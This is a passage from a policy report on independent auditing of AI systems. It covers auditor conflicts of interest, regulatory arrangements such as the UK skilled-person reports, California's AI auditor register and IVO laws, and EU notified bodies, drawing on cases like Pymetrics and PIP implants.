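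Northeastern's safeguards protected its findings but did not widen the audit's scope. The researchers agreed not to question Pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths guideline. They also examined only the tests that Pymetrics ran before employers used a model. Those tests used past players of its assessment games as stand-ins for future applicants.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues later studied what happened to real applicants. Pymetrics gave them data on about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022 and had no right to edit or veto the research. Overall, its models recommended Black applicants at 0.90 times the rate of white applicants, above the guideline of 0.80. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants at 10.62% of the positions with enough data. These positions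 received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants.

Northeastern's report can still be true despite this, because a model can pass with a reference group and fail with actual applicants. But the agreed scope limited what the auditors could discover, as it did in the HireVue audit. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability.

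### Ties between evaluators and AI developers

Evaluators of the leading general-purpose models depend on a handful of developers. Even a nonprofit that refuses their money needs their permission to examine the next model, so for these evaluators F includes lost access as well as lost fees.

Some professions limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and 11 to stay below 10%. There may not be enough frontier developers for this, so Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit or having auditors also work for other kinds of AI company.

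Many of the people qualified to audit frontier developers own shares in one, often because they used to work there. They may be unable to sell their shares quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors. They would instead bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A recent employee could still help with a narrow technical question as a subcontractor.

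An auditor who hopes to work for the developer also has a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that assessors may later join the companies they evaluated. Changing who pays for the audit will not remove this incentive, which is why rules such as California's cover auditors' employment as well as their fees.

Evaluators have begun to set their own rules. Eight organisations, including METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, AEF-1, payment should not depend on an audit's results, and evaluators must disclose financial dependence. The payment rule, like upfront payment for credit ratings, prevents a client from buying a particular result, but evaluators still have an incentive to please clients who might hire them again.

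### Comparing the remedies

A levy can separate an auditor's income from any one client. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million each at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would manage the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. But if contributions are voluntary, companies that dislike the results can stop paying, so the fund may avoid offending its contributors as a group. A compulsory levy would solve this, although someone would have to decide how much auditing is enough. Capital spending is also a crude measure of risk, since a cheap hiring tool can harm many applicants.

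If companies paid a levy but still chose their own auditors, they could continue to choose lenient ones. A regulator could assign auditors instead, but if it did so at random, it might send a specialist in biological weapons to audit a bank's chatbot. Every new auditor also needs time to learn how a system works. The regulator could draw from a shortlist of suitable auditors, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of effort. Neither solution helps much if only two auditors are qualified.

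Insurers could also hire auditors. An insurer that has to pay for a failure wants accurate information before it sets the premium. After a boiler explosion killed a person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. AI is harder to insure because, as Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge, a failure could cause losses around the world at once. Insurers also have little reason to look for problems that are unlikely to lead to claims. Rejected applicants will not sue, for example, if they never learn that a hiring tool discriminated against them.

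A ban on consulting for audited companies is simpler and directly addresses the conflict at Enron. The objection is that the people who find a weakness in an AI system are often the best qualified to fix it, and small audit firms may need the income. If the ban covered only a firm's own audit clients, the firm could advise other companies, but it would still have an incentive to keep its audit fees. American law restricted consulting by auditors after Enron, yet Brundage and colleagues report that auditors still depended on their clients.

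Liability raises the penalty for a false or careless report. Northeastern's contract limited its liability to Pymetrics to the amount of the fee. If losing that fee were an auditor's only penalty, a 5% chance of losing it would be outweighed by any future business worth more than about $5,200. Higher liability would deter more, but it could drive small auditors out of the market and encourage the rest to narrow their audits and fill their reports with caveats. Courts would also struggle to identify negligence where the profession has no settled standards. A cheaper measure is to make lead auditors sign their findings, which puts their personal reputations at risk. Brundage and colleagues report that this has improved results in financial auditing.

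The Gujarat results support combining central payment, assignment of auditors and back-checks rather than relying on any one of them. This combination would suit audits of hiring tools and other systems with measurable outcomes. For frontier developers, a central fund would achieve less unless its auditors also had a right of access, because a developer could still punish an unwelcome report by denying the auditor access.

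Better audits also cost more. The flat fee in Gujarat was almost double what plants had been paying. An audit at Northeastern's price would cost a vendor earning $1 million a year about 10% of its revenue, but a vendor earning $1 billion only 0.01%. The DRCF wanted regulators to weigh the benefits of new audit requirements against their costs to firms. Small employers could save money by sharing one audit of a vendor's tool, but the Pymetrics data show that results can differ greatly from one position to the next. It may be better to limit compulsory audits to high-risk uses, or to subsidise small firms' audits with a levy on large ones.

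Strict rules can also concentrate the market, because large audit firms can more easily afford insurance, secure premises and separate teams. Brundage and colleagues describe this pattern in product testing, where a few large organisations dominate because they can use the same laboratories and accreditations for many products. A large auditor has more reputation to lose, but a regulator may hesitate to ban one that nobody can replace. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large global accounting firms from five to four. If auditors of frontier AI are equally scarce, they may doubt that a regulator would ban them. The regulator would then need to encourage new auditors before it could credibly threaten to ban existing ones.

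## The positions a regulator can take

A regulator can examine AI systems itself, leave the work to others and read their reports, or do something in between. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, by Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal (2017), offers a model for comparing these arrangements. It has three parties: a regulator, a target whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary that helps the regulator change it. The intermediary might be an accounting firm, a certification body or a campaign group. Regulators turn to intermediaries for things they lack, such as expertise, staff or the trust of an industry.

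In an AI audit, the auditor is the intermediary and the auditee is the target. The auditor may take instructions from the regulator and money from the auditee, so both can influence it. Auditors can also influence the regulator, because they tell it how its rules work in practice and may use that position to argue for rules that bring them more business.

The table sets out five positions, from the most direct to the least.

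| Position | Who instructs the examiner | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by the regulator | The regulator | Taxpayers or the regulated industry | The regulator | The regulator, subject to the courts |
| Ordered expert report | The regulator sets the scope, though the firm usually signs the contract | The firm | The regulator, often through the firm | The regulator |
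| Approved auditors | The firm, under the regulator's rules | Usually the firm | The firm, and the regulator if the rules require it | The regulator, unless it has agreed to accept the auditor's certificate |
| Licensed private regulators | The government sets the outcomes, and the private regulator decides how to check them | The firm | The private regulator | The private regulator over the firm, and the government over the private regulator's licence |
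| Reports only | The firm | The firm | The regulator | The firm, unless the regulator opens an investigation |

### Inspection by the regulator

Inspectors who work for the regulator have no client to please, and no contract with the firm limits what they may examine. They can also have strong legal powers. According to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can demand a company's data and code and, in some cases, compel people to attend interviews. The CMA has also used digital mystery shoppers to study price comparison sites.

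The weakness is coverage. The DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023) reports that Ofcom, the communications regulator, employed close to 50 experts in data science and machine learning. That is a large team for a regulator, but the experts also had other work, such as building models to study content moderation tools.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, audited organisations that develop or provide AI for recruitment. It found considerable room for improvement in how they complied with data protection law and managed the risks of AI, according to the DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025). The audits were voluntary, and if the best-prepared organisations were the most willing to take part, the rest of the industry may do worse on both.

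### Ordering a firm to pay for a report

Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the UK's financial regulators order an expert report on a firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a member of the DRCF, calls the expert a "skilled person". The expert can be an accountant, a lawyer or someone with technical skills. The DRCF suggested using the same model for digital companies.

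Suppose the FCA worries that a bank's savings chatbot is recommending investments. Under *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, a chapter of its handbook, the FCA would normally first discuss the problem with the bank, including whether there is a better way to get the information than an expert's report. It would then send a written notice setting the report's scope and timetable. The bank usually proposes an expert for the FCA to accept or reject, but the FCA can also name one or offer a shortlist. The FCA considers whether the expert is skilled and detached enough. Someone who helped to develop an information system, for example, may be the wrong person to judge it.

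The bank signs the contract and pays the expert, but the contract must require the expert to tell the FCA about any breach of the rules that could affect the FCA's decisions about the bank. The bank must also waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this. The bank and the expert cannot change these terms without the FCA's consent. The bank normally sees the report first and can comment on it, but the FCA can ask the expert for working papers and any drafts the bank received, so it can check whether the bank's comments softened the findings.

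The Act also obliges the firm's current and former suppliers to help the expert, if their services relate to the matter under review. This duty, which a court can enforce, could be especially useful for AI, because a bank may have bought its chatbot from a developer that would otherwise keep its systems closed. The DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports that companies that assess AI said access was hardest to gain when another company had developed the system.

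The FCA can instead appoint the expert itself, for instance when a matter is urgent or sensitive. The expert then reports directly to the FCA, but the firm still pays. Firms make most of the appointments. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* lists 31 reviews, and the FCA appointed the expert in five of them. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, it ordered eight more between April and June 2026 and left the appointment to the firm in all eight.

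Only 11 expert firms carried out the 31 reviews. They may want other work from the companies they examine, but they also want the FCA to keep approving them. This gives the FCA influence over the firms that a regulator lacks when it has no say in who performs an audit.

The 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost an average of £2.5 million each. At that price, the method suits a serious concern about one firm better than routine checks on thousands of systems. It also has little track record with AI. Only one of the 31 reviews came under technology and information management, though some of the others may have covered software too.

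The model has nonetheless spread to Ofcom, which has a similar power under the Online Safety Act 2023, and to the ICO, which gained one under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO can now require an organisation to commission and pay for a report to assist an investigation, according to the government's *Data Use and Access Act factsheet*. The organisation nominates the expert and the ICO can reject its choice, according to Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform* (2025). The law firm Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* dates the power to 5 February 2026. Before then, the ICO sometimes asked AI developers or their customers to commission an outside audit during an investigation, but it needed their agreement.

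### Relying on approved auditors

A regulator that wants to cover many systems can approve a group of auditors and let firms choose among them. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme works similarly. The National Cyber Security Centre and a private body, the IASME Consortium, developed a security standard for small businesses. A business can assess itself or have an approved company carry out a technical check, and its certificate shows which it did.

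How much control a regulator gives up depends on how it treats an auditor's certificate. It may treat the certificate as one piece of evidence and still investigate the firm. Or it may agree in advance to accept an approved auditor's verdict as proof of compliance, which gives firms more certainty but makes the auditor's mistakes much harder to correct. The DRCF called delegated oversight a weaker form of regulation, which a regulator might accept to cover more systems than its own staff could.

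### Licensing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private bodies more responsibility than auditors have. An auditor usually checks a firm against criteria written by someone else, whereas private regulators would write the detailed requirements themselves, monitor firms and penalise violations. The government would set the required outcomes, license the private regulators and audit their performance. Firms would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

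For hiring software, the government might require employers to avoid practices that disadvantage protected groups without justification. A private regulator that wanted a licence would have to show that its methods achieved this. In banking, a private regulator might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems perform. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage investment in such tools, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. A private regulator could also hold licences in many countries and adapt its service to local requirements.

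The proposal addresses two problems. Legislators and officials struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough, which Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. Leaving those requirements to industry creates a democratic deficit, because companies then make choices about values that should belong to elected governments.

One objection is that firms would choose their own regulators and might prefer lenient ones. *Informing Possible Futures* (2023), a background paper for a workshop on AI regulation, warns of a race to the bottom in audit markets. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argues that private regulators would not compete on how well they achieved public goals, because each would have to meet the government's targets to keep its licence.

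This reply works only if the government can measure the outcomes. It could probably count the fraudulent transactions that banks' systems approve. But a government that wants to prevent a rare catastrophe may not learn that a private regulator has failed until the catastrophe happens. Vague outcomes also bring back the democratic deficit. If the government requires only that a tool be fair, for example, the private regulator has to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness.

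The government also has to decide how to reward private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of competing regulators and AI companies to warn against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to how closely regulators were looking, and regulators would then have little reason to improve their methods. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the reward when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This again requires a government that can discover what its private regulators have missed.

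Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which such a market would probably regulate. That is a reason to look closely at who would set the outcomes, though not to dismiss the proposal. Hadfield and Clark do not expect regulatory markets to suit every case.

### Receiving reports only

The most limited role for a regulator is to collect reports that firms have commissioned or written themselves. The DRCF mentioned that a regulator could require firms to submit audit results before they release a system, as happens with some medical devices, or run a confidential database to which auditors contribute voluntarily.

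A regulator can collect audit reports without checking them. This costs little, and a large collection of reports might reveal problems that no single report shows. But the regulator cannot tell true reports from false ones. Gujarat's environmental regulator was close to this position before the 2013 auditor experiment.

### What the DRCF proposed

People the DRCF consulted suggested that regulators, unable to audit every system themselves, could say when audits should happen, set standards, help auditors get access, make sure someone acts when an audit finds harm, and tackle misleading claims about AI. An audit might happen before a system launches, at regular intervals or after someone raises a concern.

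The DRCF turned these ideas into six hypotheses about what some regulators might do, and named a possible drawback of each. The last column of the table gives the replies to its call for input.

| Hypothesis | Drawback the DRCF saw | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| H1: Clarify how outside audits can help firms show compliance | Firms may have less freedom to try new kinds of audit, and the courts may have the final say on compliance | General support, since firms may see little reason to commission audits otherwise |
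| H2: Publish guidance on how to conduct audits and report the results | Guidance may fall behind new harmful practices, or be too general to follow | General support, but guidance takes a lot of work to write and update |
| H3: Help standards bodies turn legal requirements into testable criteria | Some requirements may be impossible or inappropriate to test | General support, with warnings that firms could manipulate tests, for example through their choice of data |
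| H4: Create secure ways for auditors and the public to share information with regulators | The information may be poor or hard to interpret | Many opposed it because of the risk to security and trade secrets |
| H5: Accredit auditors, some of whom could certify systems | Accountability may suffer if there are no rules on how open audits must be | Generally positive, but several warned of high costs for regulators and audit firms |
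| H6: Expand regulatory sandboxes, where firms test systems under a regulator's supervision | Firms may have to approach several regulators separately | Positive, provided that sandboxes are cheap and easy to use |

Private individuals sent 16% of the 31 responses, companies 26%, and other organisations, including civil society groups, 58%. The respondents included Meta and Microsoft, whose systems might be audited; Deloitte, which might sell audits; and Which?, a consumer organisation. The DRCF summarised their views with words such as "many" and "several" instead of giving counts for each hypothesis, so the replies are more useful as a list of arguments than as a measure of support.

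Respondents disagreed about how much choice firms should have. One wanted firms to have some say in whether their audits were internal or external. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Response to the Digital Regulation Consultation Forum consultation on algorithmic auditing* (2022) called for compulsory external audits of any system that might affect people's access to work or its terms and quality. It supported accreditation, but argued that organisations offering only simple bias audits would not be qualified enough, because a wider impact assessment is needed.

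### What happened after the consultation

The DRCF planned three projects for 2022/23: improving regulators' own auditing skills, studying how outside audits could support regulation, and making the purchase of algorithmic systems more transparent. In September 2023 it said some of its members might rely on outside auditors for skilled person reports or for monitoring whether companies kept their promises to the CMA.

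The DRCF then interviewed companies that sell AI assurance. They said their clients bought it mainly for the sake of their reputations, but that foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act were becoming more important. The companies were giving priority to audits under those laws and were not yet ready to offer assurance for newer British rules, including the online safety regime. Many wanted regulators to create demand for assurance, from which they would profit.

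By January 2025, Ofcom, the ICO and the FCA had each explained how outside assurance might fit their rules. Ofcom recommends that online services consider the results of outside assessments when they assess their risks, and the ICO looks for evidence of external audits when it conducts its own. The FCA says that firms may use assurance techniques but remain responsible for complying with its rules. A firm cannot treat an auditor's certificate as proof of compliance under any of these positions.

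The DRCF has since put more effort into its members' own skills. In April 2026 it announced a refreshed group in which regulators share experience of auditing AI (DRCF, 2026). In November 2025 the group had discussed members' legal powers, and in March 2026 how to use them to get better information from firms. It planned to look at live and synthetic tests and, four years after the DRCF proposed H5, at existing certifications and accreditations for AI systems and their auditors.

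The DRCF also made limited progress on H6. Its Thematic Innovation Hub opened in October 2025 with AI agents as the first topic, but the hub's stated purpose is dialogue between industry and regulators (DRCF, 2026), which is looser than a shared place to test systems. The 2026/27 workplan adds research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks (DRCF, 2026).

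### What a regulator gains and loses by delegating

An invented example shows what is at stake in the choice between inspections and audits. Suppose firms use 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 break the rules. The regulator inspects 20 systems at random and detects 90% of the breaches among them. On average, it finds about two:

20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8

Now suppose auditors examine all 1,000 systems but detect only half the breaches, because they have less access and weaker powers. They find 50. If they truthfully report only one in five of those, the regulator learns of 10:

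1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10

Even these unreliable auditors tell the regulator about more breaches than its own inspectors find. They would do so as long as they reported more than 3.6% of the breaches they detected.

Of the 1,000 systems, 100 break the rules, and the auditors report only 10 of them. The other 90 get clean reports because the auditors missed 50 breaches and concealed 40. If the auditors raise no false alarms, the 900 sound systems also get clean reports, so 90 of the 990 clean reports, or 9.1%, are wrong. That is only slightly below the 10% of all systems that break the rules. A customer therefore learns almost nothing from a clean report, but may trust the system much more because of it.

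| Arrangement | Breaches the regulator learns of | Share of clean results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random inspections | 1.8 | 1.1%, but only about 18 systems have a clean result |
| Audits of all systems, 20% of detected breaches reported | 10 | 9.1% |
| Audits of all systems, 60% reported | 30 | 7.2% |
| Audits of all systems, 100% reported | 50 | 5.3% |

If the regulator stops inspecting because the audits seem to find more, the direct loss is fewer than two breaches, but the auditors also learn that nobody will check their work. If they then report only 2% of the breaches they detect, the regulator hears of one, which is fewer than it used to find by itself.

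The regulator could instead use its 20 inspections to recheck systems with clean reports. The rechecks themselves would find only 1.6 more breaches. But if they persuaded auditors to report 60% of the breaches they detect, the regulator would learn of another 20. Most of the inspections' value would then come from their effect on auditors.

Twenty rechecks may be too few to have that effect. Each false report would have about a 1.8% chance of exposure, so the penalty would have to exceed 55 times the fees an auditor expects to lose by telling the truth. The regulator could recheck more reports or concentrate on auditors with suspicious results.

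The regulator would also have to distinguish dishonesty from error. When an inspector finds a breach despite a clean report, the auditor may have concealed it or missed it, and in this example honest misses are more common. The auditor's working papers could help show which happened, so a regulator that approves auditors could copy section 166 and insist on a right to see them.

These numbers support the DRCF's suggestion that outside audits may work better alongside a regulator's own assessments than in place of them. Auditors can cover more systems than the regulator could afford to assess itself, and its own inspections give them a reason to be truthful.

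### What extra inspections add

In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) found that more inspections do not necessarily improve behaviour. They worked with the state's environmental regulator to raise the number of inspections to the prescribed minimum at a randomly chosen group of plants, while other plants stayed under the usual regime.

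The regulator became more than twice as likely to inspect the plants in the first group and to cite them for violations. But it did not find a larger number of extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit, or impose costly penalties more often. The plants complied only slightly more often, and their average pollution did not fall significantly.

The explanation is that the regulator's staff normally used their discretion to target the plants they suspected of the worst pollution, and largely reserved costly penalties for those plants. The extra inspections went to randomly chosen plants, so most of them turned up violations that the regulator was unlikely to punish heavily. From records of about 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator, the researchers estimated that an extra inspection cost a plant, on average, about half as much as an ordinary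 one.

Good targeting would also help in the invented example, where the regulator would find nine breaches instead of two if half of the 20 systems it picked broke the rules. Audit reports, complaints and tips from staff could help it choose. This is another reason to combine audits with inspections, even if some audit reports are unreliable.

An AI regulator may find it harder to target inspections than Gujarat's pollution regulator did. Officials who have dealt with a factory for years may know roughly how much it pollutes, but a biased hiring tool can look the same from outside as a fair one. A new regulator might therefore need to inspect at random at first, to learn which kinds of system tend to fail, and could target more of its inspections later. It would still need to inspect some systems at random, because an auditor who could predict the inspections would need to be truthful only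 about those systems.

The 2018 study also gives reason for caution about penalties. As in the 2013 experiment, the regulator put most of its effort into extreme violations, so information about lesser ones had little effect.

### Public or private auditors

Private auditors recruit from the same small pool of specialists as governments, so they also face the skills shortage that supporters of private auditing usually cite in its favour. Many of the companies the DRCF interviewed struggled to find people with the full range of skills, from cyber security to machine learning. Smaller companies lacked staff, and larger ones could lack expertise in specialised areas such as facial recognition. Delegating audits to private firms does not remove the shortage, although these firms may ease it by serving clients in several countries.

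A regulator that delegates everything may also lose the ability to judge the reports it receives. It needs its own engineers to set the scope of an expert review, notice a missing test or recheck a result. The DRCF's investment in its members' skills makes sense for this reason, even if outside auditors eventually do most of the work.

Public auditors do not depend on fees from the firms they examine, but they can still be influenced. Some of the academics and campaigners the DRCF consulted warned that large technology companies might capture the regulators as well as the auditors, by lobbying regulators while they design the audit rules. A government may also treat a company leniently, for instance because it uses the company's products or sees it as a national champion.

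To protect a body that oversees AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving it several sources of funding and drawing a good share of its board from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also want the auditing system to be legitimate in several countries, so that no single government can control it. These measures spread influence among more parties, but could slow decisions or leave nobody clearly responsible for a failure.

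The better choice depends on what the examiner has to do. Private auditors seem well suited to repeated measurements, such as a hiring tool's selection rates, because a regulator can easily check their figures. The case for public inspectors is stronger when a firm may be hiding evidence, because they can compel it to answer and have no contract to lose. An ordered expert report is a middle option that suits a regulator with the legal power to investigate a firm but without the specialists to do it.

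## Admitting, supervising and disciplining auditors

A regulator that relies on private auditors needs a way to keep out incompetent ones and remove dishonest ones. It can check auditors before they take on clients, or examine their completed work. The table lists the main tools, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What someone checks | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Who the auditor is and what methods it claims to use | Whether the claims are true |
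| Professional certificate | Whether a person has passed an exam or completed training | The employer's independence, and how the person works on a real audit |
| Accreditation | An organisation's competence, procedures and independence, measured against a standard | Most individual audits, and competitors that never applied |
| Licence | Whatever the law sets as a condition of doing the work at all | The work itself, unless someone also inspects it |
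| Inspection of finished audits | The auditor's files, and sometimes the audited system | Audits outside the sample |

An audit firm might calculate impact ratios for hiring tools incorrectly. A register would show the firm's name and its stated method. Its staff might have learned the right formula for an exam, and an accreditation assessor might notice the mistake in a sample file. A licensing authority could stop the firm from trading, but only if it learned of the problem. An inspector who recalculated the ratios from the original records would find the error.

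Some of these tools already exist for AI. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched a certificate in AI auditing in 2025, and ISO/IEC 42006 gives accreditation bodies a standard for judging firms that certify AI management systems. But a scheme's label can be a poor guide to how strict it is. California's new register is legally equivalent to a licence, because auditors must join it to do the work, but it checks almost nothing before admitting them.

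### California's register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

In the earlier drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), that term meant an audit that a state law required. It now means any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law, so it includes voluntary audits. The emphasis on controls suggests that the definition is aimed at governance audits, and it is unclear whether someone who only measured a tool's selection rates would have to register. The definition also doesn't require the auditor to be an outsider, so the ban, read literally, might apply to a company's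 own staff. The agency can write regulations to settle these points.

To register, an auditor provides contact details, any certifications it holds, the California laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. An earlier draft would have required that procedure to be detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the audits met industry standards, with documents to support any claims of accuracy. The final law requires only references to the standards the auditor uses and a description of the basis for its claims. It doesn't require the agency to check any of this before issuing a registration number. The register must state that a listing is not an endorsement by California, but auditors must display the number in their advertisements, where customers could easily mistake it for an endorsement.

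The duties after registration are more demanding. The auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist, and keep the supporting evidence for ten years. Its report must describe the scope, the results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. Readers need this information, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee.

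An auditor may not examine its own work or take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count. The employment rules weakened as the bill progressed. The version described in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

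The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the auditee only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. The longer bar, which was dropped, would have needed an exception to California's rules against restricting where people may work, and it might have deterred specialists from becoming auditors. But without it, auditors can still move straight into jobs with auditees, which Koivula and Tlaie warned about.

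The 12-month limit on former employees now covers only people whose old job gave them material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. Someone who used to run a developer's payroll could therefore audit its safety testing straight away. This change is easier to defend, since the person would not be judging their own former work and the pool of qualified auditors is small.

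### Discipline by complaint

Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate a registered auditor after it receives a report of misconduct. It may remove the auditor from the register for a violation and refer the auditor to the Attorney General, but it must first give written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The bill sets no fines of its own.

It also provides for no routine inspections, so detecting a false report depends on complaints. An auditee that has received an undeserved pass is unlikely to complain, and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's own staff are the most likely source, and the law forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report violations. That protection is valuable, but a small firm whose two partners agree to cut corners has nobody to report them.

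Licensed accountants and their firms automatically satisfy the law's rules on independence and report content if they follow their profession's own standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and decides what to do. This avoids subjecting accountants to two sets of rules, but a standard written for checking financial controls may include little about how to test a chatbot. The Board warned in 2025 that the bill could create overlapping responsibilities and inconsistent audits.

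The register could also be expensive. The Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that the scheme in an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A global accounting firm could afford that, but $100,000 is almost the entire price of Northeastern's audit of Pymetrics. The legislature could, however, subsidise the fees.

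Auditors of companion chatbots will probably start work before the register opens. On 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of these chatbots. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines the audits in almost the same words that AB 1405 uses for covered audits. Many of the law's duties begin in July 2027, and AB 1405 is not meant to delay audits required by laws that take effect earlier. SB 1119 does have one strong deterrent of its own, since the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

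### How California's IVO law shrank

The second law of 9 September, SB 813, concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. Its sponsor, the organisation Fathom, wanted expert private bodies to develop and enforce standards that could change with the technology.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would originally have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. The organizations were similar to the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

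According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), by January 2026 the bill had moved this power to a new state commission and renamed the private bodies IVOs, which would still have certified models. By June the bill would have had the commission itself write the standards, in two tiers. A minimum standard would have tested whether a system complied with state law, and an advanced one whether it did substantially better than the law required. Only IVOs were meant to apply the advanced standard.

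The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care, transport and finance. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or binding, since binding rules would have to go through public comment and judicial review. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) treated these objections as serious and suggested adding staff or expert working groups. Lawmakers then dropped the commission and gave a smaller task to the existing Government Operations Agency.

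The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet and when they should lose the title. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, metrics and methods. The agency must consider whether they can assess risks, have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain free of the auditee's control. Reasons to suspend an IVO include misrepresentations in its audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

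An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, has the same rule. Under both, assessors still have an incentive to please clients who might hire them again.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its methods and any changes to its governance or funding, but not its findings. Under the January version, IVOs would have reported on whether existing safeguards were adequate, giving lawmakers more information about AI but less about the auditors. An IVO can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

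SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and it reserves no work for IVOs. The designation will matter only if customers or insurers ask for it or later laws require it, although an audit under a recognised standard does count as relevant evidence in a lawsuit. The state will judge whether an auditor's methods are good enough, but it no longer has to write any standard for AI systems themselves.

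The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, and rivals may check one another's influence, but they share an interest in lenient auditors. The law does not specify the balance of members, so the companies' influence depends heavily on whom the agency invites.

Other American governments are considering similar schemes. Connecticut has a pilot programme. Virginia's law only orders a study of how to license IVOs, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, though WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) calls California the third state with an independent verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia. In Congress, a draft bill published in June 2026 would go further than any of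 the three states by having a federal centre license IVOs, receive their audit results and suspend or revoke their licences.

### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has used approved private assessors, called notified bodies, for decades in fields such as medical devices and machinery. Each member state names an authority that designates and monitors them. Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses, may not sell them consulting, and must have competent staff and liability insurance. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation. Certificates issued by notified bodies expire after four or five years, depending on the type of system.

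Notified bodies have a limited role in AI. Companies that provide hiring or credit-scoring systems check their own compliance. Providers need a notified body mainly for some biometric systems, if they have not fully applied the European standards, and for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The amendments of July 2026 also postponed the duties that these bodies would check. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

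An approved assessor can follow its procedures and still miss a fraud, as happened with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. Inspectors from the French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010.

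In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's regulation on medical devices, adopted the same year, requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

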